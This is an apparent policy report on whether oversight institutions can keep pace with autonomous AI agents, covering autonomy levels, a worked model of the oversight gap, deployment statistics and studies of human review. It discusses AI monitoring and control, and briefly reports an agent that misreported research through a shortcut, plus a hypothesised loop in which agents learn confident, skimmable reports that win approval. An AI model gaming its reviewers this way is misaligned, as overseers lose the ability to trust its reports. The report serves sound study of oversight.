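# Building oversight institutions for autonomous AI: can they be ready before deployment outgrows them?

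## What it means to oversee autonomous AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human involvement. A chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent told to keep an office stocked with drinks looks for suppliers, compares prices, places orders and follows up on late deliveries. Companies already use agents to write software, deal with customers and run parts of their operations, often with nobody checking each step. Governments, companies and private testers have begun to build institutions to oversee these systems. People disagree about whether these institutions can be ready in time, partly because they use the same words for different things.

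The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term only for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. The second definition covers far more systems, so a law that imposes duties based on the term would apply more widely under it.

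*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows why agents need a different kind of oversight. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them, and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation. Many of the sales would probably have looked harmless to someone checking them one at a time, because the problem was in the overall pattern.

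### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. Their own running example is a research report on the economy. A simpler one is booking a train and a hotel for a wedding:

1. The user is an operator. The user plans the trip and makes the choices, while the agent suggests trains and fills in forms on command.
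2. The user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent plans and books, asking along the way whether the user prefers the early train or the cheap one. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. The user is an approver. The agent picks the train and the hotel itself and comes back only when it gets stuck or needs a sign-off, such as permission to pay.
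5. The user is an observer. The agent books everything. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels. A company could require a very capable agent to ask before every step and let a weak one do sums unattended. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of rival definitions and scales, describes an earlier scale on which higher autonomy comes with progress towards general intelligence. For oversight, the design view seems more useful because it treats autonomy as a setting that a regulator could ask a company to change.

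Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines by remote control, and cites driving automation as a field where such levels became a basis for regulation. A known weakness is that a level records who decides and who acts, but not whether the person involved understands the situation. It also covers only the user, so a Level 2 agent can be closely supervised by its user even though no public authority can see it.

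### Oversight, control and the three places where oversight happens

Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate oversight from control in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control is operational and works before or during the system's activity, through measures such as a spending cap in the software or a person who must approve each payment. They use "oversight" for either a job done by management and policymakers or a review done afterwards, such as an audit of the logs or an accident report. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one.

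A car's fuel injector operates under control but without live oversight. It works too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers set its limits in advance, which they can do because they know the conditions it will meet. Nobody has a complete description of the conditions that an AI agent with open access to the web will meet. Manheim and Homewood suggest that an AI text-adventure game, by contrast, arguably needs neither control nor oversight.

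Their distinction matters for institutions because oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by control. An inspector who spots a dangerous agent but cannot stop it can only record the danger. "Oversight" therefore has a broader meaning here than in their paper. It means watching what a system does, understanding it, and being able to correct or stop it.

Oversight can happen in three places. The first is the developer, the company that builds the model or agent, which can test it before release, watch the traffic through its own servers, retrain the model or cut off access. But the developer sees only part of how its system is used. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session of agent work, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to run generally has no oversight of what others do with it.

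The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, holds the logs, grants the permissions and can switch the agent off, but it often knows little about the underlying model. Public authorities depend heavily on what developers and deployers disclose, but they can have powers that no company has, such as the power to impose fines or order a product's withdrawal.

The European Union's AI Act similarly divides duties among model providers, system providers, deployers and authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the differences in knowledge between the companies involved. They also find that the Act implicitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use and a fairly stable risk profile afterwards. An agent that adapts and picks up new tasks fits that assumption poorly.

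### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) defines oversight demand as how much oversight a process needs, and the oversight gap as that demand minus the oversight people actually achieve.

Oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, labour and tools available, is not part of the subtraction that defines the gap. It limits how much oversight people can achieve but does not guarantee that they achieve it. A company may have good reviewers and good monitoring software but leave both idle, to save money or through negligence, so hiring inspectors does not by itself close the gap.

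Chan and colleagues define these terms for AI research inside AI companies, where AI systems increasingly write the code and run the experiments. This report extends them to agents deployed across the economy, which brings complications. Within one company, the same managers can compare the need for oversight with the supply, but across the economy the need arises at many separate deployers, and a bank's spare reviewers cannot help a hospital. Access and legal powers also become part of capacity, because an authority can review only what it has the right to see.

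The level of demand is also open to dispute because people disagree about how much delay or expense a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand without specifying its absolute level.

In a hypothetical company, AI agents take 100,000 actions a day. Reviewers check 2% of them at three minutes each, which takes 100 hours a day, or sixteen people reviewing for just over six hours each. If 2% is exactly enough, there is no oversight gap at first. A gap opens if the number of actions doubles every year while the number of reviewers grows by 25% a year.

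| Years elapsed | Actions per day | Review hours per day | Actions reviewed | Share reviewed | Irreversible actions, if 0.8% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.0% | 800 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 125 | 2,500 | 1.25% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 156 | 3,125 | 0.78% | 3,200 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 195 | 3,906 | 0.49% | 6,400 |

After three years the reviewed share is about 0.5%. Keeping it at 2% would take 800 hours a day and the company has 195, so the gap is about 605 hours a day, even though the company has nearly doubled its reviewing staff. In general, if actions multiply by g each year, review hours multiply by r, and a review takes m minutes, then after t years

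share reviewed = 2% × (r/g)^t × (3/m).

Here r/g is 1.25/2, or 0.625, so the share loses three-eighths of its value every year.

Risk-based sampling directs reviewers to the riskiest actions. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Suppose the invented company has the same proportion, and its software identifies those actions perfectly. The reviewers could then check every irreversible action at the start and after one year. They would fall just short after two years, and could check only 61% after three. This is far better than checking a random half a percent of all actions, but it postpones the shortfall by only about two years. If the software missed one irreversible action in ten, 80 a day would go unreviewed from the start.

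Halving the time per review doubles the share of actions that can be reviewed. At one minute per action, that share is about 1.5% after three years. Keeping it at 2% would require reviews of about 44 seconds, and they would have to get shorter every year after that, until reviewers were approving actions by reflex.

Slower deployment reduces the growth in actions. If actions grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, the share after three years would be about 1.2%. A one-year freeze in the number of actions, with hiring continuing, would leave it at about 1%, and the old decline would resume once the freeze ended. The share stops falling only if actions grow no faster than 25% a year.

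Combining perfect sampling with one-minute reviews does more, covering every irreversible action through the fourth year but not the fifth. Better sampling and faster review are one-time gains unless they keep improving, while the difference between the growth rates compounds.

### Why oversight might come too late

People feared that law would lag behind technology long before AI agents existed. The law professor Gary Marchant calls this the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (Arizona State University, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Sometimes an old rule stays in force after it has stopped fitting, and sometimes no rule covers the new activity.

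*The Moral Check* (2026) applies the idea to AI and attributes the delay to frictions in institutions and markets, and to the difficulty of knowing what happens inside the models. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) discusses robots and divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag means that institutions do not see deployment early enough. Institutional lag means that they cannot assign responsibility and act on what they see. Distributive lag means that help reaches displaced workers and their regions too late. The distinction between the first two is useful because an authority may see deployment in time and still be unable to act.

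David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a sharper version of the problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem but not remove Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that acts quickly and in ignorance may write the wrong law. Genus and Stirling find that later writers on responsible innovation have adopted one of his remedies, preferring decisions that people can correct later, but undervalue others, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error.

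*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a common pattern in which controls lag and then catch up, as they did with polluting cars. This experience contradicts a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make adequate control impossible. But catching up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

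According to the article, control is also harder when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined, and deployed agents seem to fit this description. Building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, looks more like civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators made monitoring easier. The comparison weakens as capable models become available for anyone to run.

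For AI agents, the argument that institutions will come too late has four premises:

1. Oversight demand grows with the number, speed and autonomy of agents.
2. Oversight capacity grows at the pace of hiring and lawmaking.
3. Tools cannot make up the difference.
4. Deployment will not wait.

If all four claims are true, the gap widens until serious harm occurs before the institutions are ready. In the invented company, the claims mean that g is large, r is small, m cannot fall far enough, and nobody will reduce g.

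*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports the claim about demand for oversight: agents already act faster and in greater volume than the legally responsible person can supervise, and the mismatch becomes acute when one person answers for many agents. The main objection is that most agent actions need little watching. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Those figures come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, were classified by Claude itself, and draw nearly half their calls from software engineering. They are a good reason not to equate demand with the raw count of actions, but they don't show that demand is flat, because if the number of actions doubles and the irreversible share stays the same, the number of irreversible actions doubles too.

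The AI Act shows how slowly oversight capacity can grow. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. Legislators have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But capacity can also grow without new laws or staff, because automating routine work frees existing people for oversight. Chan and colleagues make this point about AI researchers, and add that the researchers may spend the time advancing capabilities instead.

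On tools, Kolt sees promise in AI systems that monitor other AI systems, but notes that the monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they watch, that a failure could spread widely once people rely on them, and that monitoring identifies trouble without preventing it. Human review may also get worse if, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, using agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. The best counterargument is that agents are in some ways easier to watch than employees, because they leave extensive logs and can be monitored continuously in a way no workforce would accept. Of the four premises, the one about tools seems the most likely to be affected by new research and the least safe to treat as settled in either direction.

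The last premise rests on competition. Kolt describes a fierce race for market share among the companies that build agents, and a company that holds back risks losing customers to a competitor. The objection is that autonomy is a choice, so developers, deployers or authorities could limit an agent's autonomy without banning it. Anthropic found that people gave its models less autonomy in practice than the models could handle, so in one sense deployment is already restrained. That restraint is voluntary, though, and the same study found that users of its coding agent granted it more autonomy as they gained experience. Delaying deployment long enough for oversight to catch up would probably require an authority that could impose the delay on competitors at the same time.

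## How widely agents are deployed and what outsiders can see

Whether oversight is falling behind depends on how many agents are in use and how much they do on their own, and outsiders have few ways to find out. The most careful attempt so far is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 prominent agents using public information available at the end of 2025.

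### The AI Agent Index

The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found by having language models search the web, and compared the list with existing catalogues. To be included, an agent had to reach at least Level 2 on the five-level autonomy scale, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to show some evidence of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer valued at $1 billion or more, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills.

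That last requirement excludes coding-only assistants, specialised legal agents and everything that companies build for their own use, so the Index covers leading products rather than all deployed agents.

The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. The fields include the underlying model, which actions need a user's approval, how the agent can be stopped and any outside testing. Each expert handled the same group of fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed the entries. The team read documents and tried out demos but ran no tests of its own. A blank therefore means the team found nothing public, though the developer may have done the work without publishing it.

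Developers then had four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied in some form, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Correcting a public record about one's own product takes little effort, so the low response is a bad sign for oversight that relies on voluntary answers, though companies may feel little need to answer academics who have no power over them.

Of the 30 agents, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Any list of current agents will consist mostly of recent products, so this is weaker evidence of growth than it looks. The findings on autonomy are more useful to an overseer.

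| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running | 66% |

Browser agents and business agents, the two types that act most independently, also have the most missing safety information. A user of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, cannot easily intervene between making a request and getting the result. A business agent may start work when an email arrives, with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that act on their own and have no documented way for the user to stop them.

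Developers publish plenty about their products in general but much less about safety. The team found no information for 17% of all fields, compared with 56% of the safety fields. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it has tools, a memory and permission to spend money. Even when a company discloses a test, it may give little detail. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, names the firm that tried to break into its agents but gives neither the method nor the results.

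The AI Agent Index listed 67 systems in its 2024 edition and 30 in its 2025 edition. The 2024 edition used broader criteria, which let in coding specialists and a number of university projects, while the 2025 edition covered fewer systems in more depth, so the drop doesn't show that there are fewer agents. Only nine fields carried over unchanged, according to the 2025 edition's notes on the index's website.

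The safety findings are hard to compare for the same reason. In the 2024 edition, under a fifth of developers had published a formal safety policy and under a tenth mentioned outside safety evaluations, according to AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025), an article by one of the project's leaders. In the 2025 edition, half of the agents were covered by a published safety framework. Selection may explain some of the difference, because signing an industry safety commitment was one way to qualify for the new list, which favoured companies with such frameworks. The finding on outside testing is more informative, because only three of the 30 agents had documented third-party tests even though the new list leans towards rich and prominent developers.

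### How much people use agents

The best figures on use come from the developers' own records. Codex began as a coding agent and now also handles documents, spreadsheets and other office work. It had more than 1.6 million weekly users in early March 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and more than 5 million by June (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for general tasks, and later totals combine it with Codex. Together they had 10 million users on July 21 (鲍, *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*) and more than 35 million a week by the end of September (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). So part of the rise is a new product reaching people who already used ChatGPT. The September total is only about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

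Still, the growth is much faster than at the hypothetical company in the previous section, where agent actions doubled in a year. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's usage data, reports that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, before ChatGPT Work existed. Adoption was very uneven. In the four weeks before mid-June, fewer than 1% of individual account holders used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with accounts through an organisation and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

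Counting users gives the same weight to someone who tried Codex once as to someone who runs agents all day, though the second group accounts for much of the work. Codex produced 63.3% of all the text that organisational users generated with OpenAI's two products, although most of those users never used it. Use is most extreme among OpenAI's own staff, where the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock, which is more work than anyone can follow step by step.

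People are also giving agents longer tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request in a month that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A language model estimated the times from a 0.1% sample of users, and OpenAI advises readers in *How agents are transforming work* (2026) to treat them as "directional rather than exact".

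The time an agent runs without a person differs from the time its task would take a human, because an agent may finish a day's human work in minutes. Anthropic measured running time for Claude Code, its coding agent, from the start of a turn until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat as the user base doubled. These data end in early 2026, before most of the growth in Codex use. Both companies measured running time only in interactive use. Johnston and colleagues, for instance, exclude agents launched by a batch script, which a person is least likely to be watching.

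Anthropic again comes closest to showing how often people approve agents' actions. It estimated that humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement is also broader than approval. In Claude Code, users approve each action by hand by default. New users switched to automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

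Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible for software, where a person can run the code to see whether it works. But the interruption rate does not measure whether people interrupt the turns that most need it, and reviewers of legal or medical work have no equally quick test.

Surveys of organisations give a rougher picture. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of surveyed organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every agent action. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers reported in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. Both surveys count respondents or organisations, not actions, so a firm with one unattended agent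 sorting email may count as much as a firm whose agents move money.

### Capability can speed up too

Oversight demand may also rise because the agents themselves improve and people trust them with more. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the model's average surprise at what comes next:

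loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens (word fragments) in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Fitting two straight lines to the data puts the change in trend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

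The cause is disputed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and got the accumulated gains all at once. If so, the unusually fast progress will end, but overseers would still face several years' worth of improvement within one year, and a hiring plan based on the old trend would not have accounted for it.

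A more serious difficulty is that loss is not the same as capability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in the loss data does not appear in two broad capability indexes, and that METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output.

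We therefore cannot conclude that oversight demand now grows seven times faster, but other evidence supports the weaker claim that capability can accelerate with little warning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Use of agents does not automatically keep pace with their capability. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. But use can catch up quickly. At OpenAI, the share of AI output that departments such as legal and recruiting produced with Codex rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. Few other organisations will move that fast, but if one does, a regulator that needs a year to recruit staff could miss the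 whole transition.

### Reasons to doubt that deployment is outrunning oversight

Adoption figures often include trials. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Some experiments never reach production, and an abandoned pilot needs little public oversight. Work that agents do complete may also wait for a person, which slows the company down but can give it a chance to check the work. Johnston and colleagues point to research on coding tools that found large gains on individual tasks but smaller gains in final output, because human steps later in the process remained bottlenecks.

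Most uses also carry low stakes. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. The riskiest examples it lists, which involved hidden code for stealing access keys, averaged only 6.0, and Anthropic believes that many of these cases were security tests. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4. Outside software engineering, no field accounted for more than a few per cent of tool calls. These findings are good evidence against treating every agent as a hazard, but they are less reassuring about rare disasters, because an average over a million actions can obscure a few with very serious consequences.

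Companies also limit what agents can do. A Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers found that agent use had risen sharply over the past year, but most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an apparent retreat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August the share was 56%, still a majority. Company policy rarely shifts that far in a month, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the drop.

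Agent use is growing much faster than public knowledge of how people supervise it, but this evidence rules out the broader claim that agents everywhere act unsupervised on things that matter. Whether consequential use in particular is growing faster than oversight is unknown, because the figures that would settle it are missing.

### The numbers nobody publishes

Nobody publishes how many agents are running at a given time. Weekly user counts are a poor substitute because one person can run several agents. In a single week in June, nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at once at some point. There are also no public counts of agents deployed at each autonomy level, pilots that reach production, or irreversible actions that a person approved beforehand. Nor are there public figures for how many people review agents' work across the economy or how many actions each of them checks. Without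 these numbers, nobody outside a company can fill in the previous section's table of actions and review hours with real data.

Some of the figures may not exist anywhere. When Claude orders a financial trade for a customer's agent, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade is real or simulated. The customer can, but cannot see other customers' agents. Other figures could be published immediately, since OpenAI already measures how many agents its users run at once and for how long. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) notes that every metric in OpenAI's study comes from the company itself. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an authority that could demand usage data from these three companies could learn a good deal about the market, though not about agents that run on downloaded models.

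## Oversight inside the organisations that use agents

The people who give an agent a job are usually best placed to catch its mistakes, because they know what they wanted and can often stop the agent or undo its work. They can supervise it in four ways: setting limits and instructions before it starts, approving particular actions, watching it work, and auditing the results afterwards. Lawmakers rely heavily on this first line of oversight. The European AI Act, for example, requires human overseers for high-risk systems. Research on how people supervise agents is new and mostly concerns programmers.

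### Four ways to supervise an agent

Steering an agent requires foresight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Some developers listed files the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces they could check separately. They found it hard to know how much to explain, because an agent may miss a requirement that any colleague would take for granted.

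*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes the same difficulty in a computational biology laboratory. They observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks acceptably. The team argued about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, while a full one might give away the solution. In one small trial the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. Deployers face a similar choice, since writing detailed instructions takes some of the labour that the agent is meant to save.

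To approve an agent's action, a person must make a sound judgement about one step, often in the middle of other work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, recommends a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. If an agent asks about everything, people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, though the gap may also reflect that most commands are safe and that people may reject plans for reasons of taste.

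Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the overall rate may understate how often people would refuse in real work. The decline is more worrying, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who click quickly.

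Watching an agent as it works requires continuous attention and quick interpretation, and people rarely do it. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never actively followed the agent's reasoning, perhaps because they had given it short tasks. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

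Passi and Singh suggest showing people a few telling signs instead. Ryo (a pseudonym), the laboratory's lead researcher on the project, plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check can still miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks right. The team examined the agents' work after each run rather than continuously, so the case supports an argument about how to design live monitoring but does not test it.

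Auditing an agent's work means reconstructing what it did as well as checking its answer. In another task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The figures fell within the accepted range, but when the team checked the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

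Such reconstruction takes time. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. To answer this one question, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They observe that the companies building agents tend to supply pause buttons and approval requests, which are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Someone who can pause an agent but doesn't understand its work may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

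### Compliance units and one-off approvals

Large organisations already have people who check new technology, but they usually work apart from the people who use it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They recruited all six through a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated.

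The officials described separate compliance units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, with wide powers, including a veto over projects. Project teams approached these units at particular moments, such as when starting a project, using a new kind of data or moving from trial to internal use. Supervision largely stopped once a unit had given approval. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before submitting them.

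Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement suits agents badly. Agents produce events that need checking far more often than ordinary software projects do, and referring each one to another unit would take too long. Agents also work across departments, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Schmitz and colleagues would therefore have the departments that use agents oversee them day to day, with some central coordination and expert auditing.

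The interviews are evidence about how agencies govern digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is a forecast. It is plausible, because an approval covers the system as it was on one day, and an agent may later get new tools and tasks. The case for the proposed remedy is weaker. It would give more oversight work to staff outside the digital units, who the same officials said had few technical skills and heavy workloads. It would also reduce independence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval, and a department trying to clear its backlog does benefit. A central unit that samples the departments' decisions and can halt an agent would preserve some independence without having to see every event.

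### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

The argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes people's ability to oversee them builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The paper adds a feedback loop:

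1. People who practise less and watch passively become worse at judging the agent's work.
2. They approve more of it, and faster.
3. Developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and use them in training.
4. Later agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed reports that win approval.

This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. The evidence for its first step is strongest on attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) adds to Anthropic's experiment with a study of 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken or flawed in a way that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden flaws while feeling highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that gave no evidence about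 the flaw. Reviewers may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell their organisation that they are being careful.

The evidence on skill is thinner, and the later steps of the loop are a hypothesis. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors. That matters for training future overseers, but it does not show that experts lose skills they already have. Some users say they have lost skills, including one interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues who described their coding skills as "getting rusty".

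One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This shows that using agents is more demanding, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Ryo's plots are a small example of someone learning.

The paper's remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Managers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. They would learn more from this than from approval rates or self-reports. But it is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to rate employees. All these measures take time, which reduces the savings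 from using agents.

### What happened to review when output doubled

The best long-run measurements of review under pressure come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total output grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

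| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

If the output and review figures share a baseline, people looked at about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the number that nobody looked at grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

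Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean that much of the earlier human review was not preventing the kind of error that leads to a reversal. It does not show that the remaining review works. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reversals also rose even as the share fell. They estimate that reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

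The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may see smaller changes. But review was also thin in the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), where most changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Teams of agents and the safety lead

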